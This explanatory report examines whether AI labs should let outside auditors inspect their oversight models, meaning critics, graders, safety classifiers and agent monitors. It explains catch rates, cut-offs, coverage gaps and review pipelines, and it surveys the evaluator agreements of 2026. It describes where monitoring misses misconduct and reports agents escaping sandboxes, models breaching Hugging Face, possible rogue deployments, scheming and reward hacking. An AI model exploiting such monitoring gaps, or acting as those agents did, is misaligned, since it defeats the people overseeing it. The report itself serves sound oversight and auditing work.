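# Should AI Labs Share Their Oversight and Critic Models with Outside Auditors?

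## What oversight models are and what it means to share one

An oversight model is an AI model that checks, grades, filters or watches another AI model. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, rely on oversight models because their systems produce far more text, code and computer activity than people can review. Much of that activity comes from agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, such as by running commands and editing files.

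Suppose a lab announces that its oversight model catches nearly all misbehaviour by the agents working inside the company. An auditor, an independent body that checks a lab's safety claims, must decide whether to believe the announcement without seeing the model.

Real announcements look much like this one. Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, tests its oversight with synthetic attacks, which are records that its staff construct to contain the kind of harm a rogue agent might do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported catch rates, the share of truly bad cases that an oversight model flags, above 80%. OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT, has reported that its model flagged every record that employees had flagged independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI,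 finds neither report sufficient. Employees may notice only the obvious cases, in which case matching them proves little. And a later filter can still remove a record that Anthropic's model has flagged, so that no person reads it.

### Four kinds of oversight model

A critic is a model that describes the faults it finds in another model's work. The best-known early example is OpenAI's CriticGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how it was trained. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, partly on whether each critique caught the inserted bug. A second model learned to predict those ratings. CriticGPT, which belongs to the GPT-4 family, learned by trial and error to write critiques that the second model scored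 highly.

CriticGPT outperformed human reviewers on planted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each example. On naturally occurring ChatGPT mistakes, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

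Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) considered CriticGPT unfit for everyday use and built a successor at OpenAI, which they describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. The new reviewer can open a project's whole codebase and run the code, whereas most earlier automated reviewers saw only the proposed change. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 outside code changes a day, and authors revised their code after 52.7% of its comments. Its designers deliberately accepted a lower catch rate because engineers stop reading a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They wanted it to comment only when the likely savings, meaning the chance the comment is right times what it would save, exceed the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm.

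A grader gives a score or a verdict while another model is being trained or tested. The second model in the CriticGPT project was a grader. Trębacz and colleagues explain that a grader used in training can raise many false alarms as long as it misses little, whereas a reviewer in daily use cannot, because people must read its output. An auditor who examined only one of the two would therefore learn little about the other.

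*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a grader used in testing to judge whether attackers had extracted dangerous answers from a protected model. An AI model first wrote a rubric for each test question, listing the points a harmful answer would contain. Further calls to a model then counted how many of those points a given answer met. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half of what an unprotected model scored. The researchers chose this threshold, and the number of successful attacks they report depends on it.

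A safety classifier sorts inputs or outputs into allowed and not allowed. Cunningham and colleagues tested a system that screens conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that uses very little compute checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which uses more compute and decides whether to block them. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation.

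A monitor reads the records of AI agents at work and flags suspicious conduct. According to figures from Anthropic's disclosures collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), the company's monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts on its most-used internal platform. That is roughly 100,000 flags a week, of which people read about 50.

These monitors work after the fact. Other oversight models step in before an action takes effect, which makes the distinction between a monitor and a safety classifier less clear. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes both a classifier that stops a model's attempt to break out of a test environment before the command runs and monitors that search old transcripts for past escapes. OpenAI's Auto-review is another mixed case. When a coding agent requests permission to act outside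 its sandbox, the walled-off workspace where it normally operates, a separate agent approves or refuses the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7.

### What a monitor consists of

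A monitor's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. The weights are the closest thing to a single object that a lab could hand over or keep, but what the monitor catches also depends on other things.

An oversight model's results also depend on its instructions. Auto-review runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model that becomes a reviewer only because OpenAI tells it what to look for and gives it a security policy to apply. In the 2025 work on code review, Trębacz and colleagues got the same model to catch more bugs or raise fewer false alarms just by rewording its guidelines, which ranged from reporting as much as possible to reporting only the most serious and certain faults.

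Many monitors give each record a suspicion score, and the lab chooses the cut-off above which a record is flagged. The cut-off determines both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless records that the monitor flags. Suppose a lab's agents produce a million harmless records and 100 bad ones in a week. With a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, reviewers face 10,090 flags, of which 90 are real, fewer than one in a hundred. If the lab raises the cut-off until the false alarm rate drops to 0.1%, the number of false alarms falls to 1,000 and about one flag in fifteen is real, but the catch rate also falls, say to 70%.

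The same model, with the same weights, can therefore have a catch rate of 90% or 70%, depending on the cut-off. A catch rate doesn't show how good a monitor is without the false alarm rate, since a monitor that flagged every record would have a perfect catch rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that, for several of the versions they tested, they set the cut-off so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

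Coverage is the share of activity that the monitor reads. Labs rarely run their best monitor on everything because of the expense. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives sampling rates for its internal traffic that range from 100% for one class of agent work to 0.02% for the leftover category, with 25% for consequential actions by common coding agents. A high overall figure can hide an important gap. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored, but Charnock and colleagues point out that its monitors of model reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests during which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Safety classifiers have the same problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both the blocking and the logging, so even a classifier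 with flawless weights would have caught nothing in those chats.

The review pipeline is the whole chain from the monitor's flag through later filters to a human decision. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as three stages: an AI monitor, a stage that filters, sorts and summarises the monitor's output, and a small team that reads a minority of the surviving cases. Much depends on the middle stage. By Anthropic's figures, if 100,000 flags a week lead to 50 human readings, only one flag in 2,000 reaches a person. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated its summarising and human-review stages, as Pistillo and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues both note.

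The stages multiply. Take each rate as a share of what the previous stage let through:

share of bad conduct that people recognise = coverage × catch rate × share surviving the filters × share that reviewers judge correctly

With invented but plausible values of 95%, 85%, 60% and 90%, the result is about 44%. The lab in this example could truthfully publish the 85% figure.

The pipeline also determines how long a response takes. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

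### Six forms of sharing

"Sharing the monitor" can mean several things because a monitor has several parts. The forms below are ordered roughly from least to most disclosure.

1. The lab publishes figures. GovAI would have labs report the share of activity they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It adds that the attacks must resemble real ones, or the figures mean little. An auditor may also get a fuller written account than the public does. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged Anthropic's safety claims solely from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication and held a redaction right, the contractual power to remove material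 from an auditor's text, though it removed nothing.

2. The lab runs the auditor's test cases and sends back the results. The auditor picks the cases, so the lab cannot choose easy ones. The auditor still takes it on trust that the lab ran them through the monitor it uses every day, with the usual instructions and cut-off.

3. The auditor queries the model directly, submitting records and seeing the verdicts. This allows follow-up: an odd verdict suggests the next thing to try. Tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, seem to be of this kind. Its staff planted flaws of varying severity in real agent records to measure what Auto-review and a similar Anthropic tool miss, as Pistillo and colleagues, who work there, report.

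4. The auditor inspects instructions, code and logs on site. An auditor whose staff work inside a lab with access to some of its internal systems is an embedded evaluator. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe three weeks of such work by one employee each of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The pair could read OpenAI's internal code, its monitor's prompts and its configuration, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several previously unknown weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report.

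5. The auditor receives the weights. It can then run the model as often as it likes, unobserved by the lab, and can study the model's internal workings as well as its verdicts.

6. The lab publishes the weights, so that anyone can do the same. Some companies already do this with safety classifiers.

The order is only rough, because each form gives access to different parts of the system. OpenAI has published the code of Auto-review but keeps the weights of the underlying model. An auditor on site can find out which traffic the monitor skips and which flags the filters discard. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking for the rules that assign traffic to stronger or weaker monitors, the queues of flags awaiting review, and the logs of past incidents. The weights include none of this, so an auditor who mainly wants to know whether bad conduct comes to a human's attention might sensibly prefer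 the fourth form to the fifth.

A lab can also share tests for a monitor without sharing the monitor itself. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released data and scoring code from OpenAI for measuring how well a monitor can predict an agent's behaviour from its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Other labs can run these tests on their own systems, but the release contains no part of OpenAI's working monitor, and its demonstration program uses made-up monitor outputs.

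Weights raise a further difficulty, because handing over an oversight model's weights can mean handing over much more. If the monitor is the lab's general-purpose model under special instructions, its weights are those of a commercial product. The classifier of Cunningham and colleagues poses the problem in another way. Its first stage is a linear probe, a small formula that reads the protected model's internal state while that model is writing:

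p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the numbers that the protected model computes internally, W and b are the probe's learned values, and σ converts the result into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. W and b would fit in a small file, but they are useless without the protected model to supply ψ.

Labs could share an oversight model with four groups. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research usually work under contract and keep what they learn confidential. Regulators could demand access by law. Other labs could use a good monitor on their own agents, but they are also competitors. The public includes academic researchers, but also people interested in evasion, which means getting bad conduct past an oversight model unflagged. A disclosure that is harmless when made to a vetted evaluator may be harmful on a public website, so the form of sharing and the recipient have to be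 chosen together.

There are five main positions on that choice. Some people think labs should show the working models to vetted auditors, because a claim about a monitor means little until someone independent has tested the monitor. Others would keep the models inside the lab and have labs report results, because a monitor's details are more likely to leak as more people learn them. A third group wants the law to give regulators access, so that scrutiny does not depend on a lab's goodwill. A fourth would share oversight models with other labs or the public, so that more people can use them and find their faults. A fifth would have auditors build their own oversight models and run them on the lab's records instead of examining the lab's models.

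## What independent evaluators are shown today

Private evaluators see a lab's oversight models only where a contract allows it, and until 2026 the contracts mostly covered other work. Charnock and colleagues point out that third-party evaluators have usually tested AI models through external interfaces before release. They tested the model a lab was about to sell but did not see the monitors and graders that checked it. During 2026 a few labs began to let outsiders look at the monitors too.

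### OpenAI's contract terms in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) excerpts the company's contracts with outside testers and describes what those testers received. Before the release of GPT-5, they got early versions of the model, some of OpenAI's own test results and, in several cases, the model's raw chain of thought. Teams working on biology and cybersecurity tested models with and without safety mitigations. If those mitigations included a safety classifier, the testers could see which of their own prompts it blocked, though this is more limited than querying the classifier directly. OpenAI did not list any monitor or grader among the things it shared.

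Some outsiders reviewed OpenAI's methods instead of running tests themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with public weights, OpenAI retrained a copy to bring out its most dangerous abilities and estimate what a malicious user could do with it. Few organisations outside the big labs could have repeated that experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sending reviewers its test records and details of the method. It changed the procedure in response to their comments and gave its reasons for rejecting suggestions. OpenAI was sharing a written account, the first of the six forms, but the account described an experiment rather than an oversight model.

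Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information included the outputs of any model not yet available to the public and anything the tester had made with that model. The definition covered "versions and snapshots" of a model, so a finding about an early version could stay secret after a later version went on sale. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets. The contract's terms were also confidential, so a tester who learned that an unreleased model could deceive its overseers would have needed permission both to publish the finding and to tell anyone about the clause restricting publication.

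OpenAI says it checks draft reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Several reports have come out under this system, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on the earlier model o1. The company offers to pay all its testers, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It says no payment depends on the result.

### Four companies and METR's risk report

METR had wider access for its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that its staff could use the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received some non-public information, such as how the companies were using those models internally. METR studied the models' capabilities and alignment, and how the companies monitored them. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment",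 a set of agents that run on their own without people knowing.

By the spring of 2026, an outside organisation was assessing monitoring at four labs. It seems to have relied mainly on written accounts from the companies. An evaluator can learn from such an account that a monitor exists and roughly how much it reads, but someone has to look at the settings to find out whether the lab has set it up as described.

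### Two visits to OpenAI

Rein and Kaufman did look at the settings, during an on-site inspection at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the fourth form of sharing. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that they found weaknesses in the monitoring system, and that OpenAI says it has fixed them but METR has not verified the fixes. METR described the exercise as a pilot for giving outside researchers deep access to a company's systems.

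The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach had much tighter limits. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) call it the only external investigation of the incident. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions both sides had agreed on beforehand. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

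These limits would hamper any investigation. Investigators who may pursue only seven questions can do little to follow up a surprising answer, and without the main model they cannot test whether it would behave the same way again. The limits also affect what can be learned about oversight models, because OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning were not running on the tests where the breach began. Whether anyone could have caught it sooner depends partly on those monitors, but Goyal and colleagues mention no access to them. They add that the breach fell outside California's reporting law, which covers only a narrow class of "critical safety incidents", so what the public learned from the inquiry depended largely on OpenAI's consent.

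### The September pledges and the White House Accord

As details of the breach emerged, the heads of the leading labs promised evaluators more access. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal company systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

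Labs also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker than Altman's, because a lab could keep it by hiring an auditor and showing that auditor little. Altman's promise of "employee-like access" at least suggests a standard. An employee who works on monitoring can usually read the monitor's instructions, look through the queue of flags and ask a colleague why some class of traffic goes unread.

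Several organisations then tried to define what the promises should mean in practice. Charnock and colleagues recommended that embedded assessments cover the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models. They wanted the assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the effort "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a lab's decisions.

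OpenAI published its own list on 22 September, with four areas for assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This is reasonable for a monitor in daily use, since a description of an open gap could help someone exploit it. But the length of the delay matters, because an assessor who must wait for a fix that never comes has in effect lost the right to publish.

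### Anthropic's terms with Accenture, METR and SecureBio

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded partner on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), a team led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will attack models to find their faults, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Embedded evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, including watching models during training and speaking directly with staff. The safeguards presumably include safety classifiers, so Accenture's work would cover some oversight models. It is less clear whether its staff will only query these models or also read their instructions and code. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

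Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and Anthropic is paying Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks this is the wrong way to fund an evaluator and would prefer pooled or government money. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it still has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

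On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio, which built a well-known test of AI models' knowledge of virology, as an evaluator, but didn't specify which oversight models, if any, SecureBio would see. Anthropic was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, the victim of the July breach.

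METR has the broadest known access of any evaluator. Six of its staff can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team, and have company hardware and a workspace, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. This should let them inspect the monitors on site, if Anthropic's risk team can itself inspect them. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

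Anthropic says it chose to rely on evaluators instead of publishing everything because some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators nearly everything and have them give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Evaluators' conclusions have reached the public more easily than the evidence behind them. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction right. It also printed a table of the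 important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

The study was not about oversight models, but a report on a monitor under the same terms could be redacted in a similar way. Readers would then learn, for example, that METR considered the monitor adequate, but not the catch rate or test cases behind that judgement. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because another expert might have read the same material differently.

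By contrast, Anthropic removed nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, most likely because the reviewers had only an internal report to go on and so had seen less that was worth hiding. If so, as evaluators get deeper access, the public will tend to be able to check a smaller share of the evidence in their reports and will have to rely more on the evaluators' word.

### OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026

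On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the purpose is for outsiders to evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on what each evaluation needs: saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff. Oversight models are therefore explicitly on offer, but how much of them each assessor sees varies a good deal.

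Apollo Research has the longest assignment with a published term. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". They will study whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. This includes whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The last question is largely about monitors. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised Apollo access to monitoring systems, the behaviour they flagged, training records and unreleased models. This is another on-site inspection, within limits that OpenAI has set.

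Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

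For example, an engineer might tell Apollo's staff that reviewers routinely dismiss one category of flags without reading them. Under the rule, Apollo can report this if the review logs confirm it. If the logs don't show whether it is true, or Apollo can't access them, and OpenAI will not confirm the claim, readers will learn only that Apollo heard something relevant that it cannot share.

METR's agreement with OpenAI has two parts. METR will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The search includes failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR's staff can sample saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and testing, and the monitoring records for that run, and they set their own priorities within those limits. They can compare the transcripts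 with what the monitors flagged, which comes close to measuring the catch rate directly. The second part would be another test of the monitor itself, following the one in the summer, but OpenAI and METR have only a preliminary agreement on it.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Its researchers will use their own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models and help staff watch and debug training runs. They will not audit OpenAI's oversight tools. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, because a team whose first job is to help the lab improve its models is not mainly an auditor.

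### Transluce's six weeks

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has set out its terms in more detail than most. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December 2026, to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce staff will work on site with access to a handful of models, at least one of which exists only inside the company, and to raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many old transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. They may also run some of their own tools on the models.

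That list does not include monitors. Transluce may well inspect graders, since a test for deception usually needs some way of judging whether an answer was deceptive, and labs often use a model for this. If so, its inspection will cover graders but not monitors, though both are oversight models.

OpenAI does not pay Transluce or its staff, but it covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

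Suppose Transluce's staff find in the old transcripts that a grader passed answers in which the model was plainly deceiving the user. If OpenAI has released that model, Transluce can publish the finding. OpenAI sees the report beforehand and may request redactions of non-public information, such as the grader's instructions. If Transluce disagrees with the redactions, it can go to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If those steps fail, it can also go to the Committee directly. It can tell readers if the restrictions significantly affected its conclusions.

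If the model exists only inside OpenAI, Transluce can publish nothing about the result, though the Committee still receives the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce does not say whether it can publish them once OpenAI releases the model. This restriction is serious because a lab's internal models are often its most capable, and outsiders cannot test them independently.

Even so, the terms are better than those of 2025 in one respect. OpenAI's earlier contracts made their own conditions confidential, but Transluce and Apollo can both describe the limits on their work, so readers can consider those limits when deciding how much to trust a report.

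### Do the agreements keep the pledge?

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's agreements fall far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seem really able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to walk back. OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other safety employees before it announced the agreements.

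OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak with employees not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing important safety claims.

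The critics are right about the pledge itself. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's defence is that the access is deep and relevant, not that it is comparable. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible, but does not mention Altman's promise. He still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the partners are credible.

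Whether narrower access is enough depends on what the assessor wants to find out. A team checking a grader against a fixed set of transcripts probably doesn't need Slack. Staff conversations matter more for assessing monitors, because staff may know which alerts their colleagues ignore, or which new tool nobody has connected to the monitor yet, long before anyone writes it down. Von Arx told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and Rein and Kaufman interviewed staff during the summer test. But labs have trade secrets and personal information to protect, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, and an archive of staff messages would contain plenty of both.

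The first complaint from inside the programme came within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reports Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month project. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale also doubted that Apollo could reach a definitive finding. The project has months to run, so it is early to judge it. But Apollo's right to describe the limits on its evaluation has already proved useful, since under the 2025 contract terms it would have needed OpenAI's permission to make this complaint.

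### Who sees what

None of the published terms provides for giving evaluators the weights of a working monitor. The table shows what each group of outsiders can see of the oversight models and which form of sharing this is.

| Evaluator and lab | When | What they see of the oversight models | Form of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testers at OpenAI | 2025 | At most, how safeguards treat their own prompts | None, or limited direct queries |
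| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Report of May 2026 | Non-public information bearing on monitoring | Written account |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Three weeks, summer 2026 | The monitor's prompts, code and configuration | On-site inspection |
| Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI | Six days, after the July 2026 breach | No reported access | None reported |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Announced September 2026 | Safeguards, which its staff will test | Direct queries, perhaps on-site inspection |
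| METR at Anthropic | From October 2026 | Almost whatever Anthropic's own risk team can see | On-site inspection |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Announced October 2026 | Not specified | Not specified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, announced November 2026 | Monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | On-site inspection, within set limits |
| METR at OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | Monitoring records for one training run; a further monitor test is under discussion | On-site inspection of records |
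| Goodfire at OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | None; it applies its own tools to OpenAI's models | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Possibly the graders in selected tests; no monitors listed | On-site inspection of selected tests |

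## The case for showing vetted auditors the working models

In the agreements of 2026, each evaluator got different access to the lab's oversight models, and the lab usually made the final decision about how much to show. Supporters of wider access for vetted auditors want a common rule under which an auditor would examine the monitor, grader or safety classifier that a lab actually uses, along with its instructions, settings and records, and would promise to keep the sensitive parts secret.

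### The Evaluator Forum letter

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations. The letter's five conditions for a credible evaluation are roughly these:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. The lab does not own or govern them, does no other significant business with them and never makes payment depend on what they find.
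2. The lab hosts several evaluation organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can go straight to the lab's board. The lab can redact their reports only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
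4. The lab does not retaliate over unflattering findings, for example by suing, and evaluators can count on their funding even then.
5. Evaluators get access equal to that of the lab's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The demand for equal access matters most for oversight models. The signatories compare the evaluator with the senior employees who carry out similar risk assessments inside the lab. If those employees can read the monitor's instructions and talk privately with the engineers who maintain it, the evaluator should be able to do so too. Unlike a fixed list of what an evaluator should see, this standard would not go out of date whenever the lab rebuilt its monitoring. But a lab that tells its own risk team little would not have to tell an evaluator much either, and outsiders would struggle to find out how much the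 risk team knows.

The signatories offer the AEF-1 standard as an example of terms that the industry could adopt, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early users. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of minimum operating conditions, including "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is studying. That is a lower bar than the letter's and harder to check, because a lab and an evaluator can disagree about what is sufficient, whereas it is fairly easy to establish whether a particular employee can open a particular file.

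Apollo Research has a more specific plan to address scheming, which is when an AI model covertly subverts its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. Under this plan, an AI lab states its safety claims, and embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify them. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, Jotautaitė (2026) applies the plan to monitors and proposes six claims for outsiders to test. They include coverage (monitors run wherever the lab uses agents internally), capability (monitors would detect a rogue deployment) and trust in the monitors themselves. Trust is a concern because labs build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may share the faults of the agent it watches.

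### Four levels of assurance

A reader who knows that an auditor had an employee's access still does not know how far to believe the auditor's conclusion. In January, months before the labs made their pledges, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a scale for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
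|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the lab and speaks mainly to the properties of one system | The best existing practice; proposed as the baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the lab's statements and looks at risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading labs |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the lab's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
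| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the lab | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a lab says its monitor catches 85% of sabotage. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor the lab supplies and accept the lab's word that it is the one in daily use. An AAL-2 auditor could check the live settings. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that the lab had not prepared a better monitor for the visit or kept some of its agents out of the records. METR's work inside Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. Employee-like access alone probably cannot get an auditor to AAL-4, because a company that sets out to deceive auditors can also deceive its employees.

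Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. This suits monitors well, because a lab can make a measured catch rate obsolete in an afternoon by changing a cut-off or rewording an instruction.

### The argument and its weak points

The supporters' argument runs as follows:

1. Labs rest safety claims on their oversight models.
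2. Nobody can check such a claim without checking the model behind it.
3. Publishing the model's details would be unsafe.
4. So a small group, bound to secrecy, should examine it.

There is good evidence that labs base safety claims on oversight models. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a lab must be able to make before it can safely continue. Two of them are that its models never attempted subversion during internal use and that the lab would detect subversive reasoning. People cannot read enough transcripts to support either claim, so both depend on monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which humans respond only after probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation.

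Some safety claims don't depend on monitors, though. If a sandbox has no route to the internet, an agent inside it cannot attack another company, even if no one is watching. Charnock and colleagues treat such controls as a separate subject for auditors because they remain in place when monitoring fails. The supporters' premise holds for claims about what agents have done, but much less for claims about what they can do.

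The next premise is that checking a claim means checking the model behind it. This is true in that an auditor has to test the model, but the auditor can do so without seeing its instructions or weights. For example, an auditor can send a monitor records that contain known misconduct and count how many it flags, just as you can test a thermometer in boiling water without opening it.
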